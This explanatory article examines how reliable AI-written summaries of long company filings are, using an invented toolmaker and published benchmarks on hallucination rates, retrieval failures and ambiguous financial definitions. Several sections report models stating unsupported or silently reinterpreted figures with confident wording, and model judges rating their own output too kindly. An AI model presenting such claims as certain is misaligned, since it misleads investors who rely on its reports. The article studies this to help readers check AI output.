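# How Far to Rely on Polished AI Summaries Whose Assumptions Cannot Be Traced

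## What an AI summary of a company filing is and how it is made

An AI summary of a company filing is a short prose account that a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude) writes of a long regulatory document. A typical request turns a 200-page annual report into a single page. Investors use both general chatbots and specialised financial tools to make these summaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). The software can produce a summary in several ways, which differ in what they may leave out, and the finished page rarely shows which one it used.

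### What a 10-K contains

The 10-K is the annual report that a US listed company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. SEC rules set the order of topics, and the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains each one. The report begins with a description of the business, including its products, subsidiaries, markets and competition. Risk factors follow, generally in order of importance, though in practice companies don't use this section to explain how they address those risks. Later, in management's discussion and analysis, executives explain the year's results in their own words, including the estimates and other accounting judgements that can change the reported numbers.

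The financial statements come next. The income statement covers revenue, costs and profit over the year, the balance sheet covers what the company owns and owes at year-end, and two more statements cover cash flows and stockholders' equity. Footnotes explain the figures and often include the terms of the company's debts. Material contracts come last, as exhibits.

These parts differ in authority. An independent accountant audits the financial statements, while management's discussion is the company's own account. The chief executive and the chief financial officer certify the report, but the SEC does not vouch for its accuracy. A summary can put an audited figure and a management explanation in the same sentence, so that the reader can no longer tell from the wording which is which. A summary may also lack information because the filing itself lacks it. Most companies, for example, give their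 accountants' fees in a separate proxy statement, typically a month or two later.

### Harrow Tools, an invented example

Harrow Tools is an invented company. In its latest 10-K, it reports that revenue rose to $1,240m from $1,150m the year before, while net income fell by about an eighth, to $62m from $71m.

Harrow also reports adjusted EBITDA of $186m. EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation and amortisation are accounting charges that spread the cost of assets such as machinery and patents over their years of use. Lenders use EBITDA to estimate roughly how much debt a borrower can carry. "Adjusted" means that management has also taken out other items it considers unrepresentative of the business. Adjusted EBITDA is not a measure under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules, and a company that publishes it must show how it differs from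 the nearest GAAP figure.

Net debt (borrowings less cash) is $600m. Harrow's loan agreement has a covenant, a condition the borrower must meet, that caps net debt at 3.75 times EBITDA.

The AI summary of this filing makes 20 statements (single claims that someone could check), including "revenue grew 7.8%" and "leverage is comfortably within the covenant". Both are correct on the reported figures, since $1,240m is 7.8% more than $1,150m and $600m is about 3.2 times $186m. But each also depends on choices of definition that the summary does not disclose.

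### From 200 pages to one

Before a model can summarise a file, software has to turn it into text, which can lose content. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for organisations, does not read charts in Word documents, so a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell that there was a chart. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* advises users to convert these documents to PDF first.

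The simplest procedure is then to give the model the whole text in one pass. Models measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each model has a context window, the most tokens it can take in at once. If the filing fits, the model has every page available when it writes, but the reader cannot trace a given sentence in the summary back to the passages that led to it. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a preliminary draft on AI analysis of company disclosures, describes three steps in which the model reads the document, forms an internal representation of it and produces a judgement. It points out that the user can observe only the last step. The user also cannot see how much weight any passage had. In Liu and Liu's experiments, a risk disclosure almost stopped affecting the main model's investment judgement when the document was long, though the model could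 still report the disclosure's contents when asked.

A long filing may also not fit in one pass. According to OpenAI's undated help page, ChatGPT Enterprise has a context window of 128,000 tokens, or roughly 200 pages of text, and can fill up to 110,000 of them with uploaded documents. If a document is longer, the software gives the model the first 110,000 tokens and sends the rest only to a search index. At OpenAI's rate, 110,000 tokens are about 170 pages, so the last 30 pages of a 200-page filing would reach the model only if a search retrieved them. In a 10-K, the footnotes are towards the back. OpenAI warns that these details change, and other products have other limits. OpenAI's general help page, *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, lists document summaries as a use and allows files of up to 2 million tokens, without a figure for how much of such a file the model reads at once.

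Another procedure cuts the filing into pieces, has the model summarise each one, and then has it merge the summaries. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a framework for evaluating summaries of books, includes this method under the name hierarchical merging, along with a variant, incremental updating, in which the model keeps one running summary and revises and compresses it after every piece. The pieces in that framework might be 2,048 tokens long, or about three pages at OpenAI's rate, so a 200-page filing would become about sixty pieces. Liu and Liu cut real 10-Ks into seven to fifteen pieces.

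A merged summary is a summary of summaries, and its reader normally never sees the intermediate ones. More important, the model that writes the final page works from those intermediate summaries without the filing, so it cannot recover what they leave out. Suppose Harrow's net debt appears in one piece of the filing and the 3.75 cap in another. No partial summary can compare them, and the final step can do so only if the partial summaries kept both numbers. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports experiments from autumn 2023 that used this method, and also notes that when a key fact spans two pieces, neither contains all of it.

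Liu and Liu found out what their version had lost only by running it again and archiving every note. A risk disclosure they had planted in twelve real filings was missing from the notes every time. An ordinary user has no such archive to check. Merging can add errors as well as lose facts. Ou and Lapata (2025) found that it can amplify unsupported claims from one level to the next, which *SPD-RAG* (2026) treats as a design problem.

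To answer a user's question by retrieval, the software cuts the filing into passages and converts each passage, and the question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives the model only the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, tested such systems on 150 questions about company filings and earnings reports, using passages of 1,024 tokens and giving the model the top five. One question was about the net AR (accounts receivable, money that customers owe) of the packaging company Amcor at the end of its 2020 financial year. The answer is on one page of the annual report, in a balance-sheet row labelled "Trade receivables, net". The search has to connect the abbreviation with that row among many pages of similar tables.

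The search often failed at this last step. The basic version found the right document for 88% of the questions but on average only 34% of the pages that held the evidence. Even when Kobeissi and Langlais told the system which document to search, it found only 60% of those pages. A page-ranking model they trained found 55% without that help. These figures measure the search and are little guide to how well a current model would write from the passages it received. But they do mean that seeing the right company and year in an answer is weak evidence that the model had the right page.

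Retrieval is poorly suited to summaries because "summarise this filing" does not resemble any particular passage. Somebody has to break the request into questions, and material that no question covers may never reach the model. OpenAI says its combination of included text and search works well for specific questions but can struggle with summaries of very large documents. The standard GPT models on its page run one search per request, while its "o-series" reasoning models typically run two or three. For a document of many hundreds of pages, OpenAI suggests breaking it up and asking for a "summary of summaries". This is merging again, except that the user divides the document and has the advantage of keeping the intermediate summaries.

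Readers can seldom tell from a finished summary which of these procedures produced it, and one product can mix them, as ChatGPT Enterprise does. Some tools let readers trace part of the process. For example, AlphaSense, a market-intelligence platform described by Bloomberg Government, cites the filings in its answers.

### Why smooth prose is no sign of accuracy

A language model builds a sentence token by token, each time selecting a likely continuation of the text so far. It works the same way whether the figure it needs is in its context window, was lost in a merge, or is on a page the search missed. Unless a developer adds one, no separate step compares the finished sentence with the filing and makes the wording more tentative where the filing offers little support. Kobeissi and Langlais write that when the right passage is absent, the model can extrapolate from incomplete context and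 give "plausible but incorrect responses".

When a human analyst writes fluently about a covenant, that is at least weak evidence that they found it, because an analyst who hasn't will usually write vaguely about it. But the AI summary's sentence about Harrow, "leverage is comfortably within the covenant", would read just as well if the cap were 3.0 times EBITDA and the company were in breach. Models sometimes admit a gap, and users can ask them to. The sample instructions on OpenAI's Enterprise page include one to reply "No information found" when the document has no answer, probably because models can't be counted on to do so unasked.

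An early public case came in 2023, when Microsoft demonstrated its Bing chatbot on the earnings reports of Gap and Lululemon. The answers contained several factual errors, which CNBC reported the following week. Models have improved a great deal since, so these errors do not indicate current error rates. But they show that wrong figures in well-written prose can be missed even in a product launch, which one would expect someone to check.

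### Trust, reliance and what investors do

Trust is how firmly the reader believes the summary is right. Reliance is acting on it, for example by copying the 7.8% into a memo or lending to Harrow because leverage is "comfortably" within the covenant. The two often go together, but a reader with an hour to a deadline may use a summary they distrust, and another may trust a summary completely and do nothing with it. Errors cost money when readers rely on them. Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting one that is right, which also does harm, if only by wasting hours on reading what the summary had already got right.

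Surveys mostly capture attitudes and self-reported use. The most detailed one on this subject, *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024), questioned 2,175 retail investors, meaning individuals who invest their own money. Of these, 47.2% had used generative AI to process financial information or inform an investment decision. Among those users, 41.2% did so rarely, 26.6% monthly, 22.8% weekly and 9.4% daily or more.

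The most common task was asking for an explanation or interpretation (44.2% of users), just ahead of asking for definitions of financial terms (41.2%). Only 21.0% had summarised financial documents or information. 41.9% had used the tools on market data and 39.7% on news articles, compared with 25.4% on earnings releases and 8.8% on annual or quarterly reports such as the 10-K. The 8.8% is about 90 people, or roughly 4% of everyone surveyed. Investors with more training in accounting and finance were more likely to have used the tools on these reports.

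The sample probably overstates adoption. About half the respondents came from Prolific, an online survey platform, and the rest from Public, a brokerage app with its own AI assistant. Blankespoor and colleagues acknowledge that both groups may be more comfortable with technology than most investors. But the answers date from 2024, and investors may well use AI on filings more now. HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*, which draws on 1.7 million queries to an AI platform, describes retail investors moving from broad questions to more targeted ones.

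The survey also found that 53.1% of people who already used these tools named a lack of reliability or accuracy as a limitation, yet 80.4% of them expected to keep using the tools for investing. Continued use may be reasonable, since a tool with known faults can still save time for someone who checks its output, but the survey did not measure whether users checked.

Evidence on how investors actually behave is more limited. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the overall sentiment of AI answers about stocks correlates with same-day abnormal returns, which are price moves beyond what would normally be expected. Investors may be acting on the answers, but the answers and the prices may also both be responding to the same news, and the correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

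## How often statements and figures in AI summaries are wrong

Researchers have measured error rates in two ways. Some ask a model for one figure at a time from real filings and count the wrong answers. Others have it write whole answers or summaries and count those with at least one unsupported statement. The published rates run from under 2% to over 70%. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted, so a reader needs to know what a rate counts before using it.

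"Hallucination" is the usual word for a statement that the source does not support, and in its broad sense it includes statements that happen to be true. A summary that gave Harrow's net income as $186m would contain a hallucination in this sense, although $186m appears in the filing as adjusted EBITDA. Some people use the word only for facts or figures that appear nowhere in the source, and rates measured that way will be much lower. Researchers call a summary faithful when the source supports it.

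### Figures from 5,000 annual reports

Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos asked a language model for accounting figures from a random sample of 5,000 annual reports that companies filed with the SEC between 2014 and 2023. The questions covered 26 items, such as total assets and current income tax expense, from the main financial statements and the notes (Markelevich, 2025). The researchers supplied the data as plain text, as HTML (the format of web pages) and as XBRL, a reporting format that uses machine-readable tags to identify each figure's concept, period and unit.

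The overall error rates in the table come from Lugo (2026), *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, and the other columns come from Markelevich's account.

| Format | All figures | Main statements | Notes | Scale errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 18.24% | 16.99% | 29.19% | 8.16% |
| HTML | 15.75% | 14.70% | 28.45% | 5.81% |
| XBRL | 9.19% | 9.46% | 7.37% | 0.11% |

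The model got more than a quarter of the figures in the notes wrong when it worked from text or HTML. The overall error rates are close to those for the main statements, which implies that only about one figure in ten came from the notes. A summary that draws heavily on the notes, for debt terms, tax or pensions, could therefore have more errors than the overall rate suggests. With XBRL, the notes had slightly fewer errors than the main statements. The model also made more mistakes on larger companies and on those with more business or geographic segments or more complex accounting.

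These rates are hard to attribute to any particular chatbot. Markelevich describes the model only as an "untrained LLM", presumably one without special training for the task. Lugo names only one model, Google's Gemini. The team repeated the analysis with a newer version of Gemini, which made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML filings. So a reader can't assume that a later model has a lower error rate.

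Extracting figures also differs from summarising. The researchers chose which items the model had to find, including awkward ones. A model writing a summary chooses its own figures and will mostly pick prominent ones such as revenue, which probably makes errors rarer. But a summary contains growth rates, ratios and explanations, which these questions did not test. The answer key may have inflated the error count. The researchers used commercial databases, presumably to supply the correct answers, and if a database defines an item differently from the company, a correct reading of the filing would count as an error.

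The best row of the table to use as a guide depends on how the filing reached the model. XBRL US (2026), which promotes the format and so has an interest in the result, reports that the latest commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can find and use the XBRL inside an online filing when the user prompts them to. For someone who pastes in text or uploads a PDF, the other two rows are probably a better guide. Newer test material may bring research closer to ordinary use. *LEDGER* (2026), for example, contains 4,999 corporate annual reports with 31 figures to extract from each, and it keeps the charts, tables and narrative that plain-text tests usually drop.

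### Scale, line-item and period errors

Lugo puts hallucinations at under 2% when the model had the filing to work from. She evidently means invented figures, since she contrasts hallucinations with wrong readings of real figures. At that rate, inventions made up at most about one in eight of the errors from HTML. In the rest, the model had generally taken a number from the filing and got something about it wrong.

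Scale errors are the easiest to explain. A company prints its tables in thousands or millions and says so once, often in small type above the columns, so the model has to connect each number with a remark elsewhere on the page. XBRL gives amounts in full dollars and removes the need. If scale errors are subtracted from the overall rates, 10.1% remains for text, 9.9% for HTML and 9.1% for XBRL. Nearly all of XBRL's overall advantage therefore came from fixing scale, and roughly one figure in ten was wrong for other reasons whatever the format. (For the notes alone, the published figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to scale.)

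A scale error in a headline figure does little harm, because nobody will believe that a listed toolmaker had revenue of $1,240. The same error is more dangerous in a smaller item. If a note in Harrow's accounts lists a legal settlement as 45, in millions of dollars, and the model reads the column as thousands, the summary will either report a settlement of $45,000, which looks too small to matter, or omit it for that reason.

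In a line-item error, the model takes a number from the wrong row. Tax figures are a typical example, because current income tax expense (roughly the tax due on this year's income) appears in a note near deferred tax and total tax, and all three can be called "income tax". For Harrow, the equivalent would be the "profit of $186m", which is adjusted EBITDA and three times the net income.

A period error is the same mistake made between columns. Annual reports print earlier years beside the latest one, so a model that takes the wrong column will report Harrow's net income as $71m, last year's figure, and overstate profit by about 15%. If it swaps the two revenue columns, growth of 7.8% becomes a fall of 7.3%, and the model may well add that demand is weakening. Neither Lugo nor Markelevich gives a separate rate for period errors.

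A misread figure is harder to spot than an invented one, mainly because the most natural check, searching the source for the number, doesn't expose it. A search for an invented number finds nothing. Searching Harrow's filing for $71m leads to the net income row, and only the column heading shows that the figure is from the previous year. Its size is also plausible, since the company did report it. A reader who knows the industry would question a 60% profit margin for a toolmaker, but couldn't tell from that knowledge alone whether net income was $71m or $62m.

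### Whole summaries on Vectara's leaderboard

The software company Vectara publishes a ranking of models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations in the broad sense. It scores the models with its own detector, and it has a commercial interest in the size of the problem because it sells tools that detect and correct hallucinations.

Vectara gives each model the text of more than 7,700 articles, one at a time, and asks it to summarise each one. The articles cover ten subjects, including law, finance and medicine, and about half are technically difficult. The detector then compares each summary with its article and returns a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. A model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that count as hallucinations, excluding articles it declined to summarise.

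Each summary therefore gets a single verdict, and the rate does not directly measure how many statements are wrong. A summary with one wrong date counts the same as one with six wrong figures, and a long summary has more chances to fail than a short one.

At launch, when Gemini 3 Pro had just come out, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, which put it outside the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model and the others are much more capable at most things, so a model's general reputation is a poor guide to whether its summaries are faithful.

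These rates are much higher than those on Vectara's previous ranking, the *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which used about 1,000 short documents. Vectara expected this because the new articles are longer and harder, and it found that rates generally rise with both length and complexity. A low rate from the old ranking, which marketing material may still quote, therefore can't be relied on for long documents. Even the new articles stop at 32,000 tokens, or about 50 pages at OpenAI's tokens-per-page rate, which is a quarter of a typical 10-K. The new test also allows a summary up to a fifth as long as the original, which requires far less compression than fitting Harrow's 200 pages on one page.

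### A stricter test with much higher failure rates

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of FACTS Grounding, a comparable test run by Google's researchers. People wrote requests for summaries, rewritten versions or answers to questions about real documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and told the model to use only the document. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, act as judges. Much as on Vectara's ranking, each judge passes a response only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

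The judges also fail answers that avoid errors but are too vague to be useful. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a user asks about a company's annual financial report, wanting the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. Nothing in that reply is false, but it fails because it gives no reasons. Without this rule, a model could score well by saying as little as possible.

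The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 74.2% of the time, so about a quarter of its responses failed. The weakest in the published table, OpenAI's o4-mini, passed only 29.3% of the time. Four models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | Summaries with a hallucination (Vectara) | Failed responses (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 | over 10% | 30.4% |
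| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 38.2% |
| Grok 4 | over 10% | 45.3% |

FACTS Grounding counts evasive answers as failures, includes tasks other than summaries and uses different judges. Each of these differences can change the measured rate, and Gemini 3 Pro itself did not become less accurate between the two tests. The gap is a fairly good sign of how much a "hallucination rate" depends on the test's rules. A supplier's figure of 3% or 10% for its product means little unless the reader knows what counted as a failure, how long the documents were and who did the judging.

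Newer models did not always do better here either. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% against 74.2% for its predecessor, a difference larger than the margins of error, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0% against 69.6% for GPT-5. All these results date from late 2025, and the developers have since released newer models. Those may well be more faithful, but this record is a reason to check test results before assuming so.

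### What the automatic judges get wrong

Software checks the thousands of summaries behind these rankings against their sources, so the error rates are only as reliable as that software. Cheng and colleagues compared their software judges with human raters on 320 responses, and the counts given here are calculated from their published percentages. The human raters found 68 responses unsupported in some way and 252 fully supported. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 33 of the 68 unsupported responses, but also flagged 42 of the 252 supported ones. GPT-5 flagged 46 of the unsupported responses and 69 of the supported ones.

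These are poor results for individual verdicts. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with the human raters 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5. It would also have found no errors, which is why the researchers chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to passes and failures. A user who relied on one model to check whether another model's summary was faithful would have missed between a third and a half of the bad responses in this sample.

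The average across many responses is more reliable than any single verdict, because wrongly failed responses partly cancel wrongly passed ones. On the same 320 responses, the two judges together passed about 70% and the human raters 79%. If there is a similar gap across the full test, its failure rates are somewhat too high, and a model that failed 30% of the time might have failed nearer 20% with human raters. This is a rough inference from a small sample, but it is a reason not to treat the FACTS figures as exact.

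Judges may also score related models too generously. Cheng and colleagues use two judges from different companies because models tend to overrate their own output. The four highest grounding scores belong to models from Google and OpenAI, which supply the judges. But OpenAI's o3 scored only 36.2%, well below every Claude model in the table, so this bias can't explain most of the ranking.

Vectara's detector raises the same question. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper by the company's own staff, cites limitations of existing detection methods as the reason for building another, FaithJudge, which guides a judge model with examples of hallucinations that people have already marked. The paper reports that this makes automatic evaluation substantially better. The company's newer leaderboard nevertheless uses the ordinary detector with its fixed threshold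 of 0.5.

Even with a perfect judge, the Vectara and FACTS benchmarks would leave part of a financial summary untested. Vectara instructs the model, "Do not infer." The people who wrote the FACTS requests were instructed to avoid mathematical or logical reasoning and expert knowledge. But much of what readers want from a 10-K summary is inference. To write "leverage is comfortably within the covenant", the model has to find net debt and EBITDA, divide one by the other, find the cap, compare the two ratios and decide that the gap deserves "comfortably", and it can get any of these steps wrong. Even "revenue grew 7.8%" requires a calculation unless Harrow prints the percentage. The published error rates mostly cover restatements of what a document says, and statements that require inference are likely to be wrong more often.

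These tests also do not count omissions, except when a FACTS response leaves out so much that it fails to answer the request. A summary of Harrow's filing that never mentioned the covenant could get a perfect score.

### From one statement to a page of twenty

A rate per statement and a rate per summary can describe the same performance and look very different. Take a model that gets 2% of its statements wrong. Any single statement then has a 98% chance of being right. If errors are independent, meaning that an error in one statement makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 20 statements in the Harrow summary are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 67%. The chance of at least one error is the rest:

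1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

So even a model that is 98% accurate would make a mistake on one page in three. The table shows the same calculation for other rates. Its last row uses the XBRL error rate from the study of 5,000 reports.

| Share of statements that are wrong | Average number wrong in 20 | Chance of at least one error in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 2% | 0.4 | 33% |
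| 5% | 1.0 | 64% |
| 9.19% | 1.8 | 85% |

The 85% in the last row applies roughly to someone who asks a model to fill in a spreadsheet with 20 items from a filing. With the 15.75% rate for HTML, the chance of at least one wrong cell is 97%. The row does not show that 85% of AI summaries contain an error, because it is based on questions about selected figures, some of them obscure, and a summary with 20 statements does not consist of 20 such figures.

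Reversing the calculation gives an estimate of how many individual claims are wrong. If a response on FACTS Grounding contained 20 claims, a failure rate of 31% would correspond to about 1.8% of claims being wrong, or a little over 1% after allowing for judges that are too strict. Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% on Vectara's ranking would correspond to about 0.7%. These estimates are rough because the true number of claims per response varies and some FACTS failures were evasions.

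Still, these tests make it reasonable to start by assuming that capable models of late 2025 get around 1% or 2% of statements wrong when they repeat what a document says. At that rate, roughly one page in five to one in three contains an unsupported statement. The assumed error rate should be several times higher for figures from the notes, unless the model worked from XBRL. These tests give no error rate for ratios, comparisons and explanations, and it would be rash to assume that those are as reliable as the rest.

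### Why errors cluster

The 33% figure depends on errors being independent, but in a real summary they are often connected. If the model reads Harrow's EBITDA from the wrong column, the mistake affects the EBITDA figure, the leverage ratio, the covenant comparison and any conclusion about the company's ability to borrow. If a search fails to retrieve the page with the debt note, every statement about debt becomes less reliable. A misread table heading puts all the figures from that table on the wrong scale.

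Suppose 2% of statements are still wrong on average, but errors always occur in groups of four. A summary of twenty statements still contains 0.4 errors on average, so only one summary in ten can have a group. The chance that a summary contains any error drops from 33% to 10%, but a fifth of the statements in each faulty summary are now wrong. At one extreme, one summary in fifty is entirely wrong and the other forty-nine have no errors. At the other, no summary has more than one error, and 40% have exactly one. A 2% error rate per statement is therefore compatible with anything from 2% to 40% of summaries being faulty, and a reader can't tell from that rate alone where in that range a product falls.

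Errors are also more common in some documents than in others. The study by Farr and his colleagues found higher rates for large companies, complex companies and figures from the notes, and Vectara found the same tendency with long and difficult articles. If half of all filings are simple, with 0.5% of statements wrong, and half are complex, with 3.5% wrong, the average is still 2%, and the overall chance that a summary contains at least one error is still about 30%. But that chance is 10% for the simple filings and 51% for the complex ones. An investor who mostly reads about large companies with several divisions would face a chance near 51%, even though the published average is 2%.

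Because errors cluster, finding one in the Harrow summary is also a strong reason to doubt the other 19 statements more, especially those that use the same table, year or part of the filing. A reader who notices that the summary gives last year's net income should assume that the other figures from the income statement may be a year old too. If errors were independent, finding one would not make the other statements any more doubtful.

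## Definitions and assumptions the summary does not state

A summary can mislead even when every figure in it matches the filing. A filing usually contains several figures that could be called "revenue" or "profit", and the summary seldom states which one the model used, so readers assume the definition they already have in mind. In the Harrow summary, "revenue grew 7.8%" and "leverage is comfortably within the covenant" both mislead in this way, although neither contains a misread number.

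### Harrow's revenue and leverage

Harrow's revenue has two parts. Contract revenue comes from selling tools to customers, and leasing income comes from renting equipment out.

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract revenue | $1,140m | $1,130m | −0.9% |
| Leasing income | $10m | $110m | +1,000% |
| Total revenue | $1,150m | $1,240m | +7.8% |

"Revenue grew 7.8%" is correct for Harrow's total revenue, probably the figure most readers would want first. But tool sales fell slightly, and all of the growth came from leasing. An investor who wants to know whether Harrow's tools still sell well would mistake the sentence for good news. Checking it against the income statement would confirm the total but not reveal the fall in tool sales.

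The leverage statement depends on what counts as EBITDA. Harrow's adjusted figure of $186m includes $20m of the year's restructuring costs, which management added back to profit. The loan agreement disallows this add-back, so the lenders test the covenant against $166m.

| | Management's definition | Loan agreement's definition |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | $186m | $166m |
| Net debt of $600m divided by EBITDA | 3.23 | 3.61 |
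| EBITDA at which the ratio reaches 3.75 | $160m | $160m |
| Fall in EBITDA that uses up the room | 14.0% | 3.6% |

Harrow still complies, so the summary is wrong only in saying "comfortably". EBITDA could fall by $26m before the ratio reached the cap on management's definition, but by only $6m on the lenders' definition, and a larger fall would be a breach. Harrow's net income fell by about an eighth this year, so a 3.6% fall in EBITDA next year would be unremarkable. A shareholder who relied on the summary would think the company had about four times as much room as it has.

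### Choices that change the figure

Real filings involve many such choices. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 173 questions about company filings, each with two correct answers under different readings. Three of its examples show how far apart the answers can be.

| Question | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's operating income in 2023 | $46.75bn for the whole company | $62.87bn for its Family of Apps segment |
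| Growth in Workday's operating income | 126.8% under GAAP | 26% on an adjusted basis |
| General Electric's revenue | $67.95bn in total | $26.79bn, leaving out revenue that builds up over a service contract |

Some alternatives are more likely to mislead than others. Few people who ask for General Electric's revenue would want the smaller figure. The Workday example is more troubling because both growth rates are in common use, and a sentence with either one would read well.

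The period a figure covers can also be ambiguous. "2024" can mean a calendar year or a financial year that ended in September, and "latest results" can mean a quarter or a full year. Companies sometimes restate (correct or reclassify) earlier figures, so last year's profit may differ between last year's report and this year's. When XBRL US retrieved Koru Medical's tax disclosures by two methods, a restatement explained part of the difference between the results. A company with sales abroad may report growth both in dollars and at constant exchange rates, and one can be positive while the other is negative.

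The same label can cover different calculations. Gross profit is usually revenue minus the cost of sales, but an analysis of 350 European reports on the website of XBRL International, the organisation behind the XBRL reporting format, found that some companies calculate it differently. A summary that compares two companies' gross profits may therefore be comparing different measures, even if both numbers are correct.

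When a filing doesn't contain the requested figure, a model may substitute a similar one. Amazon does not disclose its spending on research and development. When John Turner, XBRL International's chief executive, asked a Perplexity tool for that figure, the tool gave either an outsider's estimate or Amazon's expense for "Technology and Infrastructure", which is probably much larger. Turner (2025) reports in *Beyond the Hype* that neither answer came with any sign of doubt.

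In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) use the term "frame collapse" for this kind of failure, in which a model commits to one reading of an unclear question without saying so. They studied it with questions about Indian mutual funds, where they could compute the right answer for each reading. In one test they asked for the net inflow into equity funds (money invested minus money withdrawn) and gave the models a record whose only figure was labelled "growth". GPT-4.1 reported that figure as the net inflow. The figure was the month's change in the funds' total assets, which was 2.9 times the true net inflow.

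When the only figure available measured something other than what the question asked for, three models, two of them now fairly old, gave 96 wrong answers out of 126. When every candidate figure was present and clearly labelled, they gave 7 wrong answers out of 126. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38 wrong answers out of 126 with the unclear records and mostly pointed out the problem or asked a question. The tests used illustrative figures, and Yadav and colleagues say the results show how such failures arise, not how common they are. The gap between labelled and unlabelled data still matters for filings. A model with Harrow's whole income statement in context also has the row labels, but a retrieved fragment or an intermediate summary may have lost them.

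Frame collapse also gets past the usual checks because the figure is in the source. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge answers with the data in front of it, and it passed 53 of 96 wrong ones. Adding a short description of what each data field measured helped greatly with false labels such as the "net inflow" above, and the judge then caught 40 of 44. But it still passed 42 of the 52 answers that had adopted one reading of a vague question without saying so.

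People also miss the ambiguity. Wang and colleagues showed five annotators only the questions and the relevant passages, and asked which answer they would treat as correct. The annotators nearly always agreed, and reported noticing a second defensible answer less than 8% of the time.

### Fastabend's experiment

Björn Fastabend heads the unit that collects and processes XBRL reports at BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. In his spare time, he built a tool for questioning financial data in plain English. He loaded three years of public SEC data on 100 top companies into a database, added the taxonomy (the official list of concepts that XBRL tags can name), and connected a language model. The early answers were interesting enough that he decided to test them, as he recounts in *When AI Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (Fastabend, 2026). He asked the model five times, in identical words,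 whether any companies had raised their revenue in 2024 while their net income fell.

He got five different answers from the same data. He suspected hallucination, but when he checked, every value in the answers was in his database. He then discussed the problem with Claude and learned that the SEC taxonomy has 80 revenue-related concepts. He hadn't specified one in his question, so the model had guessed, and its guess changed from run to run.

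The definition of "revenue" could change which companies appear on a list of those whose revenue rose while net income fell. Harrow's net income fell, but its total revenue rose and its contract revenue fell. It therefore belongs on the list only if "revenue" means total revenue, though neither version of the list would contain a false number.

Fastabend decided against telling users to be exact, because they would need to know the taxonomy in detail to ask a simple question. Instead, he wrote a layer of code that selects the available concept that seems to suit the question best. With that layer, the same prompt gave the same results each time. He could not say whether those results were correct, because he has no background in finance and had no independent answers to compare them with. As of July 2026, XBRL International's list of his articles included no follow-up.

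The experiment used one question and one unnamed model, and Fastabend does not publish the five answers, so it can't show how often such variation occurs. His explanation also came partly from Claude, and a model's account of another model's behaviour is weak evidence. The effect of the extra layer is better evidence, because if answers stop varying once code fixes the choice of concept, the variation probably came from that choice.

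The layer made the tool consistent, but not necessarily correct. If it always selects contract revenue, for example, it would report the wrong growth rate every time for a company that leases out most of its products, and it might leave a company that doesn't use that tag off every list. Before the fix, Fastabend could tell from the five conflicting answers that something was wrong, but a user who saw only the repeatable version would have no such sign.

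### Repeating the question

A reader can run Fastabend's test on any summary by making the same request several times in separate conversations. Different answers mean the request leaves a choice to the model, and comparing them often reveals what that choice is. If one summary of Harrow gives revenue growth of 7.8% and another gives a fall of 0.9%, the reader has found the two definitions without opening the filing.

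Current models still vary enough between runs to make repeating a request worthwhile. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three models each analysed the same financial data three times, and all three runs reached the same conclusion in 70% to 85% of cases. Variation also depends on the type of task. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that database queries stayed stable across repeated runs, while answers written from retrieved passages changed. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), Cui and Alexander ran 480 attempts at one data analysis and recommend several independent runs as standard practice.

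Agreement between runs is much less informative. Suppose a model uses Harrow's total revenue in nine runs out of ten and contract revenue in the tenth. There is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that five runs would all use total revenue and miss the second definition. The reader would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it. If the model always uses total revenue, as seems likely for such a prominent figure, more runs will not reveal the alternative.

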